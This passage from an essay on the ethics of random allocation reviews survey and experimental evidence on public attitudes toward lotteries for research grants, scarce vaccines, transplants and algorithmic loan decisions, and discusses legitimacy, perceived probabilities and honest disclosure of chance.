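The applicants the panel rejected had no chance in the lottery, so their lower support may reflect anger at the panel. Ben's position is closest to that of the applicants who passed the panel and then lost the draw, but only five of them replied, too few to show how such people feel.

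Support before the results was 74 per cent, nearly as high as among winners. This could mean that rejection lowers support more than winning raises it. But the groups applied in different years, and 68 per cent of the 2019 applicants replied, compared with 24 per cent of those the panel had rejected earlier. Researchers would need to ask the same people before and after the draw to separate the effect of losing from these differences.

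Several respondents said they accepted the lottery because the panel had already removed weaker applications, or only if outstanding ones received funding without a draw. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* cites this survey and another from 2022 as evidence that most scientists with doctorates support some randomness in grant funding. The New Zealand figures support that claim only for a small scheme with an unusual purpose, not for grants in general.

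### Patients, nurses and the public

*Lottery or Triage?* (Thomas, Roope and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 15,380 people in 14 countries between November 2020 and May 2021, when COVID-19 vaccines were scarce. Everyone read about a clinic with 1,000 nurses and 500 doses. Half read that the clinic drew names from a container, and the rest read that independent physicians studied the nurses' medical histories and chose those they believed would benefit most. Average agreement that the method was appropriate, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 37 for the lottery and 61 for the physicians.

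The physicians scored higher in every country, but support for the lottery varied widely.

| Country | Lottery | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| India | 62 | 70 |
| China | 61 | 69 |
| United States | 50 | 64 |
| United Kingdom | 34 | 66 |
| France | 22 | 54 |
| Chile | 21 | 51 |

Each respondent saw only one method, so they did not rate the lottery lower just because they were comparing it with a better option. But the description may have implied that physicians could reliably identify the 500 nurses who would benefit most. Thomas and colleagues think the gap might have been smaller if people had known how hard that would be. The results are a fair guide to how people see experts and lotteries, but they don't show what people would want if the experts couldn't tell which nurses would benefit most.

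Whether the public would give some chance to a patient with a weaker claim is a separate question that bears on the dispute between Broome and Hooker. In Keren and Teigen's kidney experiment, only 26 per cent of participants chose a coin toss between a patient with an 85 per cent chance of a successful transplant and one seven years younger with a 75 per cent chance. Yang, Melkonyan and Safra (2025) reached a more favourable result in *Fairness preferences over allocation of scarce medical resources*. They surveyed 301 people over three years about two patients of different ages, and modelled each patient's chance as proportional to that patient's claim. Equal chances were favoured by 17 per cent, while 63 per cent gave priority to the younger patient and 20 per cent to the older one. They interpret the answers as strong support for weighted lotteries.

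The contrast may come partly from asking about chances instead of coins. In another version of the intensive-care experiment, Keren and Teigen changed only the description of the random option. 30 per cent chose to "toss a coin", 67 per cent chose to "use a random device" and 78 per cent chose to give both patients an equal chance.

### Possible reasons for the dislike

People may hope somebody can find a better answer. Keren and Teigen tested this by having one doctor in the story ask whether there was any better option than chance. This raised the share choosing the coin from 23 to 40 per cent. When the story stressed that the two doctors would not give way, it rose to 48 per cent. Both increases were statistically significant, but in both cases more than half of participants still refused to toss the coin.

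People's wish for a reason is harder to isolate. Keren and Teigen describe an unpublished experiment in which a doctor can't decide between two treatments for one cancer patient and tosses a coin. Participants disliked this too, although the patient had no rival who could be treated better or worse. An ambiguous loan applicant's position is closer to this patient's than to that of someone competing for a kidney. The result suggests that people want decisions about them to rest on reasons even when they have no rival. The voting experiment supports this explanation, because people favoured unpredictable procedures that resembled a test of skill. Bouacida and Foucart also found that participants overestimated how well they would do, but to a similar degree across the procedures, so overconfidence does not explain their dislike of the lottery.

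Having some control slightly increases people's support for random decisions. Support for the lottery rose by 11 per cent when people could choose their own odd and even numbers, although this did not improve their chances. An applicant has no such control when a university uses its own random number to decide the outcome.

Researchers have tested responsibility less directly. Keren and Teigen describe a 1994 experiment in which people imagined dividing an estate between two sisters, only one of whom could have the piano. Given the choice, 63 per cent preferred that somebody else toss a coin, and 29 per cent preferred to decide themselves. People may therefore accept chance more easily when they don't have to toss the coin. But the piano also mattered less than a life, so comparing this experiment with the hospital case doesn't show whether responsibility or the stakes made the difference.

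*Solve the dilemma by spinning a penny?* (Jaffé, Douneva and Greifeneder, 2020) found a related reluctance in everyday decisions. In a survey of 461 people, those willing to toss a coin would do so mainly for easy decisions that affected only themselves. In another study, 106 students were encouraged to toss a coin about a real decision and told they did not have to follow the result, but 57 per cent still declined to toss. But in some studies that the paper reviews, people did choose chance when they had to give a reward to one of two equally deserving people.

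The evidence fairly consistently links lower stakes with greater acceptance of a coin toss. Acceptance rose from 17 per cent for the intensive-care place to 30 per cent for authorship and 52 per cent for the evening out. However, these scenarios also differed in other ways. When Keren and Teigen lowered the stakes in the medical case by giving the losing patient a 40 per cent chance of survival, compared with 80 per cent for the winner, about as many people chose the coin as before.

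People seem to accept a random draw more readily as protection against a biased decision-maker than as a way to settle a hard question. In the kidney scenario, participants rated the acceptability of a coin flip at 3.7 out of 10 on average. When the doctor was distantly related to one of the patients, the average rose to 5.5, about the same as for giving the kidney to either patient directly.

The evidence remains least certain on how people react after losing. Thomas and colleagues describe research on people who were initially passed over for a vaccine and later offered one. Those passed over in a lottery were 22 per cent more likely to refuse the later offer than those who weren't told how the doses were allocated. Refusal was more likely still under some rules that gave priority to people at greater risk. A lottery may therefore cause resentment among those who lose, but an apparently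 well-reasoned rule can cause even more.

### Public opinion as evidence of what is fair

Philosophers who write about lotteries cannot simply dismiss these answers, because they also rely on judgements about cases. Diamond appealed to people's sense of fairness about an even draw, and Hooker to readers' reactions to the case of the life and the finger. If a philosopher's judgements about such cases count as evidence, those of several hundred other people should too.

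How much weight these judgements carry depends on whether people are responding to anything relevant. The coin experiments raise doubts about this. Most people accepted giving both patients an equal chance, but most rejected tossing a coin, even though the hospital can't give equal chances without some random device. The experiments don't show whether people had failed to see this or noticed an objection only when a coin was mentioned.

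Other answers deserve more weight because they reflect differences that matter on some theory of fairness. People were more willing to use a coin when the doctor might be biased, as we would expect from Stone's argument for keeping out bad reasons. Respondents who gave one patient priority but still left the other a chance were closer to Broome's view than to Hooker's, if Yang and colleagues are right about their answers.

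None of this supports the specific claim that disagreement between models is a reason for a draw. People who had just learned about such disagreement chose the draw less often than any other option. They also preferred to give ambiguous people the favourable outcome automatically, which fits the earlier argument that a bank with enough money for everyone should not create losers. They had heard no argument for randomising, so their opinion is weak evidence that the argument fails, but Ali and colleagues can't cite public opinion in its support.

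If "desirable" means that people want random decisions, the survey is direct evidence against the claim, at least for Americans considering these eight tasks. But the respondents' opinions do not settle whether a draw would be desirable in the sense of being good for the people affected. A draw would give a chance to people the original model would refuse, while those it would approve would no longer be certain of approval. The respondents did not know which group they would be in.

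### Acceptance as a condition of legitimacy

An institution has legitimacy when people have good reason to accept its authority to decide, even when a decision goes against them. Courts and public agencies need legitimacy more than an airline does, because people usually can't take their case elsewhere. Keren and Teigen describe two American judges who got into trouble for tossing coins, one to settle where two children would spend Christmas and the other to choose between 20 and 30 days in jail. The Michigan Supreme Court said that the first had damaged public trust in the judiciary. Critics of the second objected to how the judge chose the sentence, not to the sentence itself.

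A draw could also weaken trust if people suspect that it is rigged. *Screening with tolls and damages* (2025) mentions this worry about lotteries for affordable housing and cites Whistler, Canada, which chose a waiting list partly because people perceived it as fair. The methods described earlier for proving that a draw was honest could address this worry, but not the complaint that a judge should have given a reason.

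The New Zealand applicants show that people can accept a lottery in the right setting. They had read about it before applying, a panel had screened the proposals, and the scheme was for ideas whose success is hard to predict. Their comments were about the equal merit of the proposals in the draw. A bank that wanted similar acceptance would have to persuade applicants that they were about equally good risks. Telling them that most had some chance would probably not be enough.

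Acceptance also varies by country. A hospital might find enough support for a vaccine lottery in India but very little in Chile. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Starke, Baleis and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 39 studies and found that almost all the data came from Western democracies, with 23 of the studies from the United States. Institutions elsewhere should be cautious about applying the results to their own public.

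But acceptance alone cannot make a procedure legitimate, because an institution could win acceptance by hiding the role of chance. The university might train a model from a random seed, or ask a panel to write reasons for decisions that another panel would have made differently. People would probably like this better than an open draw, just as they preferred rock-paper-scissors to a lottery. Their acceptance would then depend on not knowing how much chance affected the result. It would carry more weight if they still accepted the procedure after learning how often the models or panels disagreed.

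In the survey by Meyer and colleagues, a fixed model does better on this test than a draw, since people preferred it even after learning that another model was equally good. Both did much worse than human review. An institution that cares about legitimacy therefore has some reason to send ambiguous cases to a person, provided that the person can tell the applicants apart. If reviewers can't, that reason weakens once the public learns this.

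### Disapproval as a cost

An institution might think a draw is fair and still count people's dislike of it as a disadvantage, because applicants may be distressed, complain or stop using the service. The vaccine refusals are an example of practical harm, since a person who resents the lottery may later go without protection.

The survey gives a rough idea of how strongly people dislike random outcomes. People chose an option about 22 percentage points less often when it came with a small inconvenience, such as longer waiting times or more advertisements. The gap between human review and a random outcome was more than twice as large. For tumour detection, access to the care plan and job probation, the inconvenience made no significant difference. So many people would apparently tolerate a small inconvenience to avoid a random outcome. The voting experiment can't provide a similar figure,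 because people gave up no expected money by rejecting the lottery.

Counting people's dislike of a draw as a reason against it can also count the same objection twice. If Ben dislikes the draw because he thinks it unfair, the institution should first decide whether he is right. If he is, the unfairness is already a reason against the draw. If he is wrong, his distress is still real, but it would be strange to give his objection as much weight as a sound one.

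A similar question arises about hope. Heidari, Barocas and colleagues (2022), in *On Modeling Human Perceptions of Allocation Policies with Uncertain Outcomes*, build on evidence that people treat small probabilities as larger than they are, and large ones as smaller. One common formula for the perceived probability, due to the economist Drazen Prelec, is

w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^α),

where p is the true probability and α is between 0 and 1. If α is 0.65, a chance of 1 per cent feels like about 6.7 per cent, and a chance of 90 per cent feels like about 79 per cent.

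Suppose a university has one place for 100 people. The perceived chances add up to 1 if it gives the place to Ana, but to about 6.7 if it gives everybody a 1 per cent chance, although 99 people get nothing in both cases. An institution that wanted its policy to feel generous would therefore spread tiny chances as widely as possible. This may be part of the appeal of saying that most people have some chance.

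The same formula makes widespread risks feel worse. If 100 pedestrians each have a 1 per cent chance of being searched, their perceived risks add up to 6.7 searches for each actual search. Heidari and colleagues find that the total perceived harm is lowest when a policy puts a limited group at risk and leaves most people with no risk. They do not recommend such policies, and they note that experts disagree about whether public decisions should take account of misperceptions.

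A defender of lotteries should treat hope and dislike in the same way. If the pleasure people get from overestimating their chances counts in favour of a draw, the displeasure other people feel about draws must count against it. An institution that sets aside this displeasure because it comes from a mistake should also set aside the inflated hope.

### Correcting misunderstandings

Some objections to a draw rest on factual mistakes, which an institution can try to correct. Applicants may think that one of the models must be better when the data can't show which, or that all human reviewers would give the same answer. In the experiments, more people accepted the coin after the story mentioned the lack of a better option, which suggests that correcting the first belief would persuade some applicants, though not most.

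A hospital that replaced "coin toss" with "equal chance" could expect much more support, but patients would know no more about the decision. It would be more honest to name the device, explain why the hospital is using it and state each patient's chance.

Other objections involve no factual mistake. An applicant may understand that the models are equally accurate and that the draw is honest, and still want the bank to give a reason for refusing a loan it could afford to make. Explaining probability would not answer that complaint. Anyone who claims that a draw is more justifiable because it gives people a chance has to answer it with an argument about what the bank owes applicants.

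Meyer and colleagues suggest studying whether people become more comfortable with random outcomes when they learn more about how models make mistakes. In a useful version of that study, researchers would present the arguments on both sides and include loans, university places and release before trial. They would also tell some participants that the original model had refused them, and others that it had approved them, before asking whether they wanted a random draw.
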